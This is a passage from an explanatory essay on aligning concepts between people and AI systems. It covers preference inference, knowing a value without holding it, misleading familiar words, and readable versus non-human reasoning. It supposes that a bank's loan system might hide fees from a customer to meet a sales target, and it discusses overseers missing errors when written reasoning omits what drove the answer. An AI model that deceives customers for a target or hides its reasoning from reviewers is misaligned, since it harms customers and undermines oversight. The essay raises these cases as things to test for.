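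Rane and colleagues illustrate how the problem can arise with the example of Alice, who prefers coffee from a bakery to coffee from a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building, but she doesn't realise she can walk through it, so she goes to the restaurant. In simulated mazes of this kind, the usual method inferred the wrong preference with high confidence. The joint method inferred the right one, even though the simulated person had reached the preferred goal in only one of three mazes. The researchers also showed the routes to 100 people, whose judgements were much closer to the joint method's than to the usual method's.

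Alice seems to lack a belief more than a concept, since she presumably knows what an unlocked building is, but the method treats the two alike. The example also shows that a system can understand people without being limited to human concepts. The successful observer knows about a route that Alice has overlooked and can work out how things look to her. For giving instructions, it matters that the system has our concepts available, and any further concepts it has need not get in the way.

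Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue more generally that people and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values. That order may be too strict. A child can learn to share toys while still working out what fairness is, and sharing helps the child understand it. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a research review, similarly describes aligning values as a repeated process in which people and machines adapt to each other. It also lists difficulties in expressing human values as a constraint on this process.

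### Knowing a value without holding it

A system can understand a moral concept without caring about it. A con artist needs to know what trust is, and understanding it better helps him cheat more people. The owner of the bakery might correctly infer that Alice would much rather have his coffee, and use this to raise the price. A network that can simulate both a kind character and a cruel one probably uses much the same concept of suffering for both.

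Some philosophers would object that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be cruel without being at least slightly moved to avoid it. On their view, a system that is never moved has only learned what other people call cruel, like a historian who knows how medieval doctors classified illnesses. Such a system could use the word perfectly in conversation and still lack the concept, which makes the concept harder to detect. Other philosophers think a person can make a moral judgement and be completely unmoved by it. On either view, correct answers to questions about cruelty don't show that a system will avoid being cruel.

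Developers therefore also need to see what a system does when acting on a value would make it harder to meet another goal. The bank could give its system a target number of loans to sell and check whether it hides the fees from Lucie when that would help it meet the target. Shared concepts let the bank say what it is testing for and recognise a failure. They are necessary for teaching a system a value in words, but they don't ensure that the system will hold it.

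### Familiar words and misplaced confidence

A model's familiar words can mislead people in the same way as a foreign word that resembles one in their own language. English speakers will look up a German word they don't recognise, but they may assume that *eventuell* means "eventually". It means "possibly", so someone who reads that a parcel will *eventuell* arrive in March may wait for a parcel that never comes. Similarly, if a bank tells its system to treat applicants fairly, the system might agree with the staff about every case they check but apply a different standard to unusual applicants. The staff couldn't tell this from the word "fair". The staff may also come from a culture whose judgements the model matches less closely than those of Western users.

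OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, shows that even experts can face a problem like this. In September, OpenAI released the proof as a paper in ordinary mathematical language and as Lean code, which a computer can check. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two did not match, according to Hindustan Times. Hansen thought that the Lean code did contain a solution, and OpenAI said that its models might have produced two different proofs. Readers could still have wrongly thought that the computer had checked the argument in the paper. This case involves two documents rather than a non-human concept, but a check on a model's concepts could fail in the same way, by testing something other than what the users had in mind.

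This danger is a reason to test whether a system shares a concept, including in unusual cases, but it does not make shared concepts less valuable. Hewitt and colleagues' names for machine concepts, such as sentiment_M, could remind people to run such tests. An obviously foreign vocabulary would be a stronger warning, but it would make it much harder for people to give instructions or notice mistakes.

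### If less human-like reasoning works better

DeepSeek found that rewarding a model for keeping its reasoning in one language slightly reduced its performance. If Silver and Sutton are right that there are better media of thought than human language, requiring human-like reasoning could reduce performance more. Developers would then have to decide how much performance to give up for reasoning that people can follow.

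Suppose a hospital's AI system misjudges 5% of scans, and doctors catch half of these errors by reading its reasoning, which leaves 2.5% of scans misjudged. A system whose reasoning they can't read misjudges 3%, so it is more accurate by itself but leaves more errors uncaught. If it misjudged only 2%, the hospital would do better with it, provided its errors were no more serious.

The value of readable reasoning therefore depends on how many errors readers catch. They will catch fewer if the text leaves out what determined the answer. They may also miss errors they are prone to themselves, such as those due to belief bias. But people have long experience of such mistakes and know roughly where to look for them, whereas an unfamiliar method might fail in ways nobody thinks to check.

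Human-like reasoning matters less when people can check the result itself, as with a Lean proof or a chess game. Even with a Lean proof, someone has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. For a loan decision or a medical treatment, evidence about the result may arrive only years later, after the harm.

A correct result that nobody understands is also less useful to people who want to build on it. Caraiani said mathematicians need to know why something is true, not only that it is true. OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI.

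This suggests a compromise in which systems reason in whatever way works best and people learn the useful concepts afterwards. The AlphaZero study, an early attempt at this, shows that it could take a lot of work. Four of the world's best players studied concepts that the researchers had selected for being teachable, but still missed AlphaZero's move in more than half of the new puzzles.
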